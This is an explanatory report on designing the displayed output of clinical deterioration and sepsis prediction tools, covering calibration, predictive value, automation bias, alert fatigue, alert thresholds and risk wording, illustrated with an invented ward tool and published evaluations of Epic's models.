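# Designing the output of clinical predictive tools: meaning, limits, response and disagreement

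## What a predictive tool shows and how its use goes wrong

A clinical predictive tool is software that estimates a patient's chance of a stated event, such as sepsis, cardiac arrest or death, and shows the estimate to the staff caring for that patient. On general wards, most of these tools are early warning scores. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that vital signs often worsen around 24 hours before a patient goes to intensive care or dies, and that staff sometimes miss the change. The simpler scores use vital signs alone. Hospitals across NHS England use one of these, NEWS2, which leaves out age, frailty and blood tests. Other tools run a statistical model on the electronic health record. The best known is the Epic Deterioration Index, from the records company Epic. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention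 for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) reports that hundreds of hospitals use it.

A good model can still fail to help patients, or even harm them, if the people who see its output misunderstand it or cannot act on it. Designers of that output first need to know what happens between the patient's data and the clinician's decision.

### From patient data to an alert

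*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford Hospital uses the Epic index on its general medical wards. Every 15 minutes, the model takes the most recent values of 31 measures from each patient's record. A logistic regression, a formula that weights each measure and converts the weighted sum into a chance, turns these values into a number from 0 to 100. This number is a risk score, meaning a number or category that a model assigns to a patient to express the chance of a stated event. Here the event is transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest, death, or a call to the rapid response team, the critical care staff who come to the ward when a patient worsens. A risk score is not always a probability, and a 65 on this index does not mean a 65% chance that one of these events will happen.

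The "most recent" values a model uses may be hours old. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* points out that staff often enter vital signs and laboratory data late or inconsistently. A score that the model computes at 2 p.m. may therefore rest on a breathing rate from 10 a.m.

The hospital then chose 65 as the threshold, the score at which the tool alerts, after comparing past patients' scores with what happened to them 6 to 18 hours later. That period is the prediction window, the time after scoring in which the event would have to occur. The clinicians left out the first six hours because a warning so close to the event would give them no time to respond usefully.

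An alert is the message that the tool sends or displays once a score crosses the threshold. Stanford's alert took three forms: an icon beside the patient's name in the patient list, a banner across the top of the patient's chart, and a message to a mobile device. The icon is a passive alert, which users have to look for, while the mobile message is an interruptive one, which breaks into whatever they are doing. It also matters who receives the alert, because physicians at Stanford spend the day walking between units and read the record on mobile devices, while nurses stay on one unit with a computer on wheels. The hospital planned to alert only physicians at first and add nurses later.

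A response pathway is an agreed sequence that sets out who acts on a tool's output, what they do and by when. At Stanford, the clinician who receives an alert first examines the patient and judges whether the alert is accurate and relevant. The team then meets briefly, works through a checklist, agrees on any changes to care and writes down the plan.

By this point the tool has reduced 31 measurements to one flag. Any information the clinician needs to judge that flag has to come from the screen or the bedside.

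### An invented ward tool, and four ways to count

This report uses an invented example, the ward tool, and adds to it as design questions come up. The tool scores adults on general wards for their risk of transfer to intensive care or death within 24 hours. Of 1,000 patients it scores, 20 will have one of these events. This 2% rate is plausible, since Holdsworth and colleagues counted 152 unplanned transfers and rapid response events in 6,232 hospital stays at Stanford, or 2.4%. For simplicity, each patient gets one score, whereas a real tool would rescore patients throughout the day.

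For now the screen shows each patient's name, their risk as a bare percentage, and a red flag if that risk is above a provisional threshold. Suppose the threshold flags 60 of the 1,000 patients.

| | Event within 24 hours | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 932 | 940 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients the tool flags among those who will have the event. Here it is 12 of 20, or 60%. That is high compared with early warning scores in common use, which often detect fewer than a quarter of events.

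Specificity is the share of patients who will not have the event that the tool correctly leaves unflagged. Here it is 932 of 980, or 95%. Even with this high specificity, the tool flags 48 patients who will not have the event, because such patients far outnumber those who will.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event, here 12 of 60, or 20%. A nurse with a flagged patient wants this figure. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that sensitivity and specificity are generally treated as stable for a given test, while predictive values change with how common the event is. On a quieter ward, where 5 patients in 1,000 have the event, the same software with the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 3 correct flags among 52, a positive predictive value of 6%.

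A tool is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, of 100 patients given a risk of 20%, about 20 should have the event. If only 8 do, the tool overestimates risk at that level. Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to patients who will have the event than to those who will not. If 20 of 1,000 patients have the event, a tool that gives every patient a risk of 2% matches the observed frequency exactly but is useless for deciding whom to see.

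Good discrimination with poor calibration is more dangerous than the reverse, because the model appears to work. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that discriminate almost equally well. At the same 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206. Anyone who checked only discrimination would have rated the second model very slightly higher.

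### When the user misreads the output

Four things can go wrong after the tool produces its output. The user misreads it, follows it when it is wrong, dismisses it when it is right, or agrees with it but nothing happens. An auditor can easily confuse misreading, dismissal and inaction, because all three may leave the same record of an alert, no change in care, and a patient in intensive care by morning. The remedies have little in common. For example, rewording the screen won't help a doctor who understood it but had nobody to call.

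Misreading is the simplest of the four. A doctor on the evening round sees a red flag and the number 22 beside a patient's name. The number means a 22% chance of intensive care or death within a day, eleven times the ward average. The doctor takes it for a low score out of 100, assumes the flag is marginal, and goes on to the next bed.

The opposite mistake also happens. A colleague remembers from training that the tool has "60% sensitivity" and tells a flagged patient's family that the chance of intensive care is 60%. Among flagged patients, the chance is 20%. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* reports that medical students and professionals often confuse positive predictive value with sensitivity and leave out how common the condition is.

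Breast screening is the standard example. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* assumes a mammogram with 90% sensitivity, a false positive rate of 9%, and cancer in 1% of women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 9 in 98 chance of having cancer, or about 9%, far below the test's 90% sensitivity.

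Stanford's designers removed the score from what clinicians saw. They judged that the model did not discriminate well enough to support fine comparisons, and they did not want users to think that a patient at 80 was in more danger than one at 70. Clinicians saw only that a patient was at high risk, with a statement that such patients had a 1 in 5 chance of needing the rapid response team or intensive care in the next 6 to 18 hours. Users can no longer tell a borderline patient from an extreme one, but with a model this weak, preventing the misreading seems worth that loss.

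### When the user follows wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on the output of an automated system. The idea comes from human factors research, much of it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In its January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which the user follows wrong output, and omission errors, in which the user fails to act because the tool gave no prompt. The FDA adds that automation bias grows in urgent situations, because the user has too little time to weigh other information.

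A commission error might begin when an assistant records the pulse and breathing rate of a 71-year-old woman who has just walked back from physiotherapy and has not yet sat down. The ward tool flags her. The doctor on call, who has never met her, orders fluids and asks for an intensive care review without repeating the observations. Both readings would have returned to normal after ten minutes' rest.

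The omission error is less noticeable. A man of 58 has no flag because he is one of the 8 patients in the table whom the threshold misses. His wife tells the nurse that he isn't himself. The nurse glances at the list, sees no flag beside his name, and leaves his next observations for the usual time, four hours away.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call this second case "AI Omission Trust", meaning that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as positive evidence of safety. They argue that it is not automation bias, because automation bias needs a recommendation to over-rely on and here there is none. Their argument rests on thought experiments, and the FDA's definition of automation bias covers the same behaviour. Whichever term is used, a safeguard that starts when an alert appears, such as asking the doctor for an independent judgement first, does not start for a patient who has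 no alert. The harm is also hard to trace, because an incident report will record a clinician's oversight and not mention the software.

The absence of a flag is more reassuring when a tool's sensitivity is higher. For the ward tool, 8 of the 940 unflagged patients have the event, so having no flag lowers the risk from 2% to a little under 1%. Stanford's threshold had a sensitivity of only 20%, so an empty list should have given a nurse there almost no reassurance. If each hospital stay counts once, about 122 of the 152 events would have occurred among unflagged patients, whose risk would have been 2.0%, compared with 2.4% for all patients.

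A predicted probability can be right even when the event does not happen. Of the ward tool's 60 flagged patients, 48 will not have the event even if the tool works exactly as designed, and an extra set of observations for each of them is a sensible response to a 1 in 5 chance. The output is wrong when it rests on a bad or out-of-date measurement, when the patient is of a kind the tool was never meant for, or when the model is poorly calibrated on that ward. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An auditor who judges reliance only by outcomes will blame clinicians for appropriate decisions that happened to turn out badly.

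### When the user dismisses right output

At three in the morning, a junior doctor covering several wards gets her ninth alert of the night on her phone. She went to see each of the first eight patients and found nothing wrong. The ninth patient's breathing rate has been climbing since midnight, but she closes the alert without opening it.

Her experience is consistent with a working tool. If each flag has a 1 in 5 chance of being followed by the event, the chance of seeing eight flags in a row without an event is about 1 in 6.

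She is suffering from alert fatigue, a decline in attention to alerts after many that were false or useless. Researchers disagree about the mechanism. One account is cognitive overload, in which the clinician receives more information than there is time to deal with, and another is desensitisation, in which the same alert loses its effect through repetition. Designers would address overload by showing less information in total, and desensitisation by repeating the same message less often.

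Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia and found that the failure can begin at several points. Some doctors stopped noticing alerts, which one of them called "part of the furniture". Others recognised an alert by its layout and closed it unread ("it's an ECG one, cancel"). Others had read a message carefully once, decided that it did not concern them, and relied on that decision from then on. A few found alerts tiring because reading and answering them properly took so much effort. Many of the doctors who closed alerts on sight did not feel fatigued. They thought they were being efficient, and they may well have been right when the alerts were irrelevant.

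This makes dismissal hard to measure. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* cites figures of 49–96% for the share of alerts that clinicians override, and notes that overrides are frequently justified. Such a percentage can combine two different acts. A dismissal is closing or ignoring an output without acting on it. An override, in the strict sense, is a deliberate and recorded decision not to do what the output suggests. The doctor at three in the morning dismissed her alert. If she had examined the patient, found a reason to disagree and written it down, she would have overridden it, and a colleague could have checked her reasoning.

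### When everyone agrees and nothing happens

The ward tool flags a man with pneumonia. The nurse and the doctor both see the flag and think it is right. The doctor plans to come after finishing an admission downstairs, and assumes the nurse will ring if the patient gets worse. The nurse assumes the doctor has already called intensive care. Two hours later, the patient's care has not changed.

Hospitals describe a rapid response system as having two limbs, an afferent limb that detects patients at risk and an efferent limb that delivers help. In this case detection worked and nobody misread or doubted the output, so a better model or a clearer screen would have changed nothing. Holdsworth and colleagues criticise earlier deterioration tools on similar grounds. They argue that designers typically assumed an alert would lead directly to action by whoever received it, and left out how nurses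 and doctors communicate and whether they share the same understanding of the risk.

Even a careful design can leave part of the response unspecified. At Stanford, the alert went to both the nurse and the physician, who were instructed to meet and work through the checklist. Gallo and colleagues report that the team also had to consider preventive measures but was not required to take any specific action. This was reasonable because patients deteriorate for many different causes and no single treatment suits them all, but it meant that a team could follow every instruction and leave the patient's care unchanged. The man with pneumonia lacked more basic safeguards: a named person to examine him, a time by which to do it, and a rule for escalation (passing the concern to someone with more authority or expertise) if that person did not come.

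## State what the score predicts, for whom and over what period

The doctor who took 22 for a low score out of 100 was guessing, because the ward tool's first screen shows the number without an explanation. A complete explanation of a score has five parts: the event, the prediction window, the patients the model covers, the time of scoring, and the care the prediction assumes. Developers settle most of these when they assemble the training data, because they have to decide which past patients to include and what to count as an event.

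### What goes wrong when a part is missing

"Deterioration" has no fixed meaning, even for a single product. Epic trained its index to predict either an escalation of care within 12 hours (intensive care, a rapid response call or a cardiac arrest call) or death within 38 hours, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023). Byrd and colleagues tested the index in eight hospitals in the US Midwest. The hospitals' records did not capture rapid response calls in a usable form, so the team counted mechanical ventilation, intensive care transfer and death. Stanford did count rapid response calls. A nurse who sees "deterioration risk" on a screen cannot tell which of these definitions applies.

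How well the model performs also depends on the event it predicts. Byrd and colleagues measured discrimination, the chance that the index ranks a patient who has the event above one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For events within 3 hours, it was about 0.85 for ventilation and 0.86 for death. For events within 72 hours, it was 0.87 for death but only 0.68 for ventilation.

Some predicted events depend partly on doctors' decisions. A patient goes to intensive care because one doctor asks for a bed and another agrees, so a hospital with few beds will record fewer transfers among equally sick patients. Because the event the ward tool predicts includes transfer, its output is partly a forecast of what doctors will decide.

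A patient can be at high risk of an event that staff are unlikely to be able to prevent. When Byrd and colleagues reviewed a sample of records, they judged 23 of 43 deterioration events clearly not preventable and another 16 unlikely to have been preventable. Staff who expect to save every flagged patient will often be disappointed and may blame the tool.

If the screen gives no prediction window, users will assume one. A 22% chance of intensive care by tomorrow calls for a visit now, while the same chance over a three-week stay may require nothing tonight. Users can also misread a stated window. Stanford's statement covered the next 6 to 18 hours, and a reader could infer that the first six hours are safe, though the hospital never claimed that.

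The patients covered matter because the same score means something different in another group of patients. Epic left labour and delivery patients out of its training data, and Byrd and colleagues also excluded intensive care patients, who had already deteriorated. *Prediction of 48-h Intensive Care Unit Mortality in Hospitalized Cancer Patients* reports a mean index of 53.5 among cancer patients in intensive care who survived the next 48 hours. That score was typical of survivors in that unit but would be well above most patients' scores on a general ward.

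Naming the patients also tells the reader which group the percentage refers to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who write patient decision aids, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it names no reference group. It suggests saying instead that every year, 10% of people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes.

If the tool produces a score at 2 p.m. and the doctor opens the chart at 9 p.m., a prediction for "the next 24 hours" is wrong by then. A clock time, such as "by 2 p.m. tomorrow", stays correct.

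A stated risk also depends on whether the developers counted single scores or whole hospital stays. In the eight Midwestern hospitals, 0.7% of scores were followed by an event within 12 hours, but 10.3% of stays included an event. Epic first validated its index using the highest score from each stay, and reported discrimination of 0.80. In late 2022, it switched to counting every score, saying this was closer to what clinicians experience, and the figure became 0.71. Designers who write "1 in 5 patients at this level deteriorate" therefore have to specify whether they mean after a single score at this level or during a stay whose highest score was at this level.

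A third way of choosing when to score patients is to work backwards from the outcome. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, built a model of death in a children's intensive care unit to test displays for it. The model used data up to 24 hours before death for children who died, and all data up to discharge for survivors. It discriminated very well, at 0.94, but this compared children a day from death with children about to leave hospital. On an ordinary morning, staff do not know which children are a day from death, and few of the others are about to go home. This did not matter for a study of displays, but a buyer shown a figure of 0.94 would need to ask how the developers had chosen the time of scoring.

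### A scale from 0 to 100 is not a percentage

A probability has to match observed frequencies, while an index only has to rank patients usefully. If Epic halved every score, the ranking and the discrimination would not change, but halving correct probabilities would make them wrong.

The Deterioration Index runs from 0 to 100, so it is easy to read as a percentage. Byrd and colleagues call the output "probabilistic" but found that it consistently overstated the risk. At scores of 68.3 and above, the positive predictive value was 10%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected thresholds from other hospitals. The table combines the review's figures with those from Stanford and from Byrd and colleagues.

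| Hospitals | Score at or above | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Midwestern hospitals | 37.4 | 2% |
| Yale New Haven | 41 | 6% |
| Yale New Haven | 54 | 14% |
| University of California, San Diego | 60 | 16% |
| Eight Midwestern hospitals | 63.9 | 8% |
| Stanford | 65 | 20% |
| Eight Midwestern hospitals | 68.3 | 10% |
| University of Michigan, COVID-19 patients | 69 | 74% |

The Michigan figure doesn't match the sensitivity, specificity and event rate that Patel and colleagues list for that study. Those would give a positive predictive value of about 41%, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong. Either value is far above the others, as expected in a group where a quarter of patients had the event.

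The table cannot show where the index works best, because the hospitals used different events, windows and ways of counting. It does show that one explanation of a score of 65 won't be right for every hospital. Stanford's "1 in 5" would have been badly wrong in the Midwestern hospitals, where the figure near that score was about 1 in 12. These percentages also describe everyone at or above the threshold, so a patient who has only just reached it will usually be at lower risk than the group's average.

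Epic's End of Life Care Index ranks patients by their risk of dying within a year. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) reports that Epic warns, in documentation available only to customers, that the score is not a calibrated mortality risk. Epic labels scores of 45 and over "high risk" and states that 25% of such patients die within a year. Among 1,283 patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford clinics, 38% of those scoring 45 or over did. More worryingly, 14% of the patients scoring below 45, labelled "low" or "medium" risk, died within the year, compared with about 1.5% of all patients in the population Epic used to develop the model. An oncologist who took "medium" at face value might have put off a conversation about end-of-life care.

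Published tests of how ward staff interpret a 0 to 100 index are hard to find, so it is unclear how often they read a score of 65 as a 65% risk. Designers can avoid the problem in either of two ways. The screen can show a percentage if the hospital has checked the model on its own wards and found it well calibrated. Otherwise, it should leave out the score and show how often the outcome occurred in the flagged group, as Stanford did.

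### The care that the prediction assumes

Almost every clinical risk model learns from patients whom doctors were treating. Its output is the risk under usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to act wants to know what will happen if she does nothing. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

risk under usual care = (share treated × risk in treated patients) + (share untreated × risk in untreated patients)

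Suppose that half the past patients with a ward tool score of 22% received early antibiotics or fluids, and that 14% of them had the event, compared with 30% of the rest, for an average of 22%. If a doctor sees a score of 22% and leaves the patient untreated until morning, the patient's risk may be closer to 30%. The exact risk without treatment is uncertain because doctors do not choose whom to treat at random, so the gap between 14% and 30% reflects both the effect of treatment and differences between the patients.

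*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes the best-known case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One model, a set of readable rules, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients in the data, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well.

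Suppose that of 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 100 have asthma. All 100 go to intensive care, where 5 die. Of the other 900 patients, 99 die. A model predicts a 5% risk of death for asthma patients and 11% for everyone else, and both figures are perfectly calibrated. The hospital then starts sending home anyone with a predicted risk below 6%. If asthma patients have a 20% risk of death without intensive care, about 20 of every 100 will now die, compared with 5 before.

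More data of the same kind would not have helped, because every asthma patient in this example received intensive care and the model had no untreated cases from which to learn the 20% figure. The researchers in the 1990s caught the error because they could read the rules. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but they could not see what else it had learned, so they decided against using it on patients.

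The pneumonia model would have failed visibly once deaths among asthma patients rose. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) is about models that can do harm and still look accurate. For example, a model might predict that 60% of one group of 100 patients will die and 10% of another, when both groups can go to intensive care. The hospital decides that the first group is too sick to benefit and stops admitting them, and 80 of them die. The model would now separate the two groups even better than before, so an auditor who checks only discrimination would record an improvement, although the policy has killed 20 people. A calibration check would show that 80% died where the model predicted 60%. But if the hospital then updates the model to predict 80%, the new prediction will seem to justify the policy.

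A tool that helps patients also changes the event rates it was built to predict. Suppose that before launch, 20 of every 100 patients whom the ward tool scores at 20% have the event, and that after launch, quick responses to the flag prevent 5 of those events. The tool now appears to overestimate risk. If the supplier retrains it on the new records, such patients will score 15%, and some will fall below the threshold and lose the response that was protecting them. The statement of meaning should therefore record when the data were collected and whether staff could see the score at the time. Byrd and colleagues avoided this problem because their hospitals ran the index in the background without showing it to clinicians.

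The phrase "with usual ward care" is enough on the screen. The longer explanation can go in training and in the supporting documents, along with the intended-use statement that regulators require. The short phrase has to keep clinicians from using a low score as a reason to withdraw treatment, when that treatment may be why the score is low.

### What to show beside the score

The display should therefore show current treatment next to the risk. For example, a nurse puts a man on oxygen, his saturation rises from 88% to 95%, and his score falls. If the display doesn't show that he is on oxygen, the lower score looks like recovery.

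The latest observations belong there too, each with its time, so that the doctor can see whether a breathing rate is four hours old or was taken straight after physiotherapy. The record will still lack some of what staff know. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* lists agitation, difficulty speaking and changes in mental status among the signs that nurses notice early, and reports that staff do not record them consistently. A model that used only the text of pages between staff performed modestly compared with the Epic index. Combining the two worked better than either alone, which suggests that the pages held information the index lacked. The ward tool should have a place for the nurse's concern next to the score. The man of 58 whose wife said he wasn't himself would then have had a concern recorded beside his name, even without a flag.

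Some evidence suggests that the trend is informative. In the study of cancer patients in intensive care, the mean index 24 hours earlier had been almost the same in patients who died within 48 hours (43.4) and those who did not (40.9). It then rose by about 19 points in the patients who died and about 13 in the survivors.

It is less clear whether a trend line leads to better decisions. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, built a display around a line of risk over time after clinicians rejected single static scores for lacking context. Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians worked through cases with and without the system. With it, they reported less mental effort and more confidence, but their diagnostic accuracy was about the same, so the added confidence is not obviously a benefit. The system also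 listed risk factors and wrote recommendations, so these results can't be attributed to the line alone. For the ward tool, a small line covering the past 24 hours seems justified because it is easy to add and clinicians ask for it, though it should mark the times when treatment changed.

Goals of care affect the appropriate response to a score more than the score itself. In the Midwestern hospitals, 11.0% of patients with a do-not-resuscitate order deteriorated, compared with 10.7% of patients with no such limit. A flag may lead to intensive care for one patient and a talk with the family for another. Stanford excluded patients receiving only comfort care from its alert-based intervention, but Gallo and colleagues, who later studied its outcomes, could not tell from their data which patients had comfort care orders at the time of a given score. A designer who wants to display goals of care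 should first check that the hospital records them in a form that software can read.

### Percentages, frequencies, words and colours

Most experiments on how to present a risk have tested patients or the general public. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reviewed 99 articles on lay audiences and rated most of the evidence weak or insufficient. The studies conflict on whether to use percentages ("20%") or frequencies ("20 in 100"). In one, people found percentages easier to pick out of a table. Of three that compared recall or recognition, one slightly favoured frequencies, one favoured percentages and one found no difference.

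The evidence is stronger for smaller choices about how to present the risk. Each extra decimal place made a percentage harder to remember, so 22% is better than 22.4%. People calculated more accurately when frequencies shared a denominator. Showing the average risk beside an individual's risk did not seem to harm recall, which removes one objection to including the ward average.

Whether to use the "1 in 5" form is harder to decide. *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* cites a suggestion to present risks as natural frequencies with a small denominator, which would favour this form. But Ancker, Benda and colleagues found in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that writing a risk as "1 in X" changes how likely it seems. The form also makes risks harder to compare, because 1 in 50 has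 a bigger number than 1 in 5 but is a smaller risk. Stanford showed the same sentence for every flagged patient, so nobody had to compare risks. The ward tool lists many patients with different risks, so a fixed "in 100" suits it better.

Risk categories such as "high" are quick to read, but people disagree about what they mean. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* found in an experiment that people who saw only words gave higher and less accurate risk estimates than people who saw words with numbers, especially when the risk was low. Tailoring the wording to the individual made estimates from words alone even less accurate, but did not have this effect when numbers were included. Both findings are relevant to ward scores, which are always about an individual and usually low. People can also disagree about what a colour means, and a colleague with red-green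 colour blindness may miss it. A word or colour can still help staff find a patient in a list, provided that the number is beside it.

Evidence on people with medical training is thinner. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) tested 167 medical students and 162 psychology students, each on two formats in random order. In the natural frequency version, 10 of 1,000 people have a virus, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. The correct answer is that 8 of the 103 people who test positive are infected, and 36% of students gave it. The other version gave the odds of infection as 10 to 990 and stated that a positive test multiplies them by eight, and only 22% answered correctly. The most common error with natural frequencies was to give the test's sensitivity as the answer, the same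 error the ward doctor made in telling the family "60%".

These students had to calculate a predictive value, whereas users of the ward tool only have to read one. The trial also had no percentage version, so it cannot settle whether percentages or frequencies work better. It does show that a screen should never leave the calculation to the user, since nearly two-thirds of the students failed even with the better format. When a second positive test was added to the problem, the success rate fell to 5% with natural frequencies and 11% with odds. A doctor who sees a score and then receives a new blood result faces much the same task, so the tool should promptly rescore the patient.

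Studies of practising clinicians mainly report which formats they prefer, which is weak evidence of how well they understand them. Nurses and doctors in Barda and colleagues' focus groups wanted risk as a percentage, with the baseline risk prominent and the trend visible. Most of the clinicians interviewed for *A qualitative exploration of clinicians' strategies to communicate risks to patients* preferred natural frequencies, because they thought patients found percentages abstract. These findings are compatible, since the first group was choosing for itself and the second for patients. The ward tool can show both, with the percentage in the main line and the frequency underneath for a doctor to read aloud to a family.

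### The ward tool's main line

The poor version is the one on the tool's first screen:

> **Deterioration risk: 22%**

The line leaves out the event, the window, the patients, the time and the care. A better version is longer, but still short enough to read at a glance:

> **22% risk of intensive care or death by 14:00 tomorrow** (ward average 2%)
>
> Of 100 general-ward adults with similar readings who receive usual ward care, about 22 go to intensive care or die within 24 hours. This score was calculated today at 14:00.

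Maternity patients, intensive care patients and those receiving comfort care only get no score at all. If the hospital has not confirmed the tool's calibration on its own wards, the 22% has to go, and flagged patients get a line about the group:

> This patient was flagged today at 14:00. **About 20 in 100 flagged patients go to intensive care or die within 24 hours of scoring**, compared with a ward average of 2 in 100. These figures are for adults on general wards who receive usual ward care.

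## Decide when the tool should alert

The ward tool's red flag has so far depended on a provisional threshold that nobody has justified. Moving the threshold changes how many patients staff have to check and how many deteriorate without a warning, but it doesn't change the model or its ranking of patients.

### The ward tool at two thresholds

At the provisional threshold, the tool has 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Suppose that a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 80% and cuts specificity to 85%. The table applies both to the same 1,000 patients, 20 of whom will go to intensive care or die within 24 hours. (The higher threshold now gives 61 alerts, one more than before, because specificity here is exactly 95% and was slightly above that in the first table.)

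| Threshold | Alerts | True | False | Positive predictive value | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 61 | 12 | 49 | 20% | 8 |
| Lower | 163 | 16 | 147 | 10% | 4 |

The 10% is an average that includes the 61 patients whom the higher threshold would have flagged anyway. Lowering the threshold adds 102 alerts, of which 4 are true, so staff make about 25 more checks for each extra patient they find.

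The lower threshold adds 98 false alerts and 4 catches, so it is better than the higher one only if one catch is worth more than about 24 wasted checks. By the same arithmetic, the higher threshold is better than no tool if a catch is worth more than about 4 wasted checks. A hospital that would accept more than 208 wasted checks for one more catch would do better to check all 1,000 patients without the tool. If the tool is well calibrated, the number of wasted checks someone would accept for one catch also gives the threshold. Someone who would accept 24 should set the alert at a risk of 1 in 25, or 4%.

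If a nurse spends five minutes repeating a set of observations after each alert, the 98 extra false alerts take about eight hours, or two hours for each extra patient found. Many hospitals would accept that. If each alert instead leads to a doctor's visit with blood tests and precautionary antibiotics, the false alerts cost far more and expose 98 patients to treatment they don't need.

The value of detecting a deterioration event is easy to overestimate, because many events may not be preventable. In Byrd and colleagues' review, all but 4 of 43 events were probably not preventable. If the ward tool's events are similar, staff would make roughly 270 extra checks for each additional preventable event they caught. This figure probably understates the tool's benefit, because a patient who was always going to need intensive care may still benefit from getting there sooner.

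These calculations assume that staff check every alert. If they have time for only 61 checks, they find 12 patients at the higher threshold. At the lower one, if they can't tell which alerts matter, they answer 61 of the 163 alerts and find about 6 patients. Lowering the threshold without adding staff would then roughly halve the number of patients found.

A hospital should therefore work out how many alerts its staff can handle before it decides when the tool should alert. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for software that monitors intensive care notes, recommends that the clinical team agree on an "alert budget" before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, so a 5% alert rate produces six alerts a day. If the unit will tolerate only two a day, and wants at least one in three to be useful, the alert rate can be no higher than 1.7%.

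A doctor who covers five 30-bed wards for a 12-hour night would get about 5 alerts from the ward tool at the higher threshold and 12 at the lower, if alerts arrive evenly through the day. The tool is not worth installing if staff can handle so few alerts that the threshold must be set too high to catch most events. In that case, the hospital needs more staff or a better model.

### Tests of the Epic Sepsis Model

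The Epic Sepsis Model scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Its history shows that alerts in real use can perform much worse than a supplier's figures suggest.

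In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that they found discrimination of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model generated alerts in 6,971 stays, nearly 1 in 5, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so the alert might have sped up treatment for 1 in every 38 patients with an alert.

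Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked at the timing more closely in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. Discrimination was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only scores from before the first sign that a doctor had acted, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score partly reflected a suspicion the doctor already had.

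In two Houston emergency departments, the same version interrupted doctors and nurses with a pop-up. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 visits in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Sepsis began within six hours of the alert in 550 of the visits with an alert. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

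Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, the new version was in use at 95 health care organisations, and more than 100 still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two in 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. The new version was better at every site. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, its positive predictive value was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for the original. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copies another's threshold could catch far more or far fewer cases than it expects.

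Some of the improvement may be an artefact of how the study defined sepsis. Patients met the definition only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and staff could see the alerts. An alert that prompted those orders could help a patient meet the definition, and the alert would then count as correct. Wong and colleagues point out this risk, but also note that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived.

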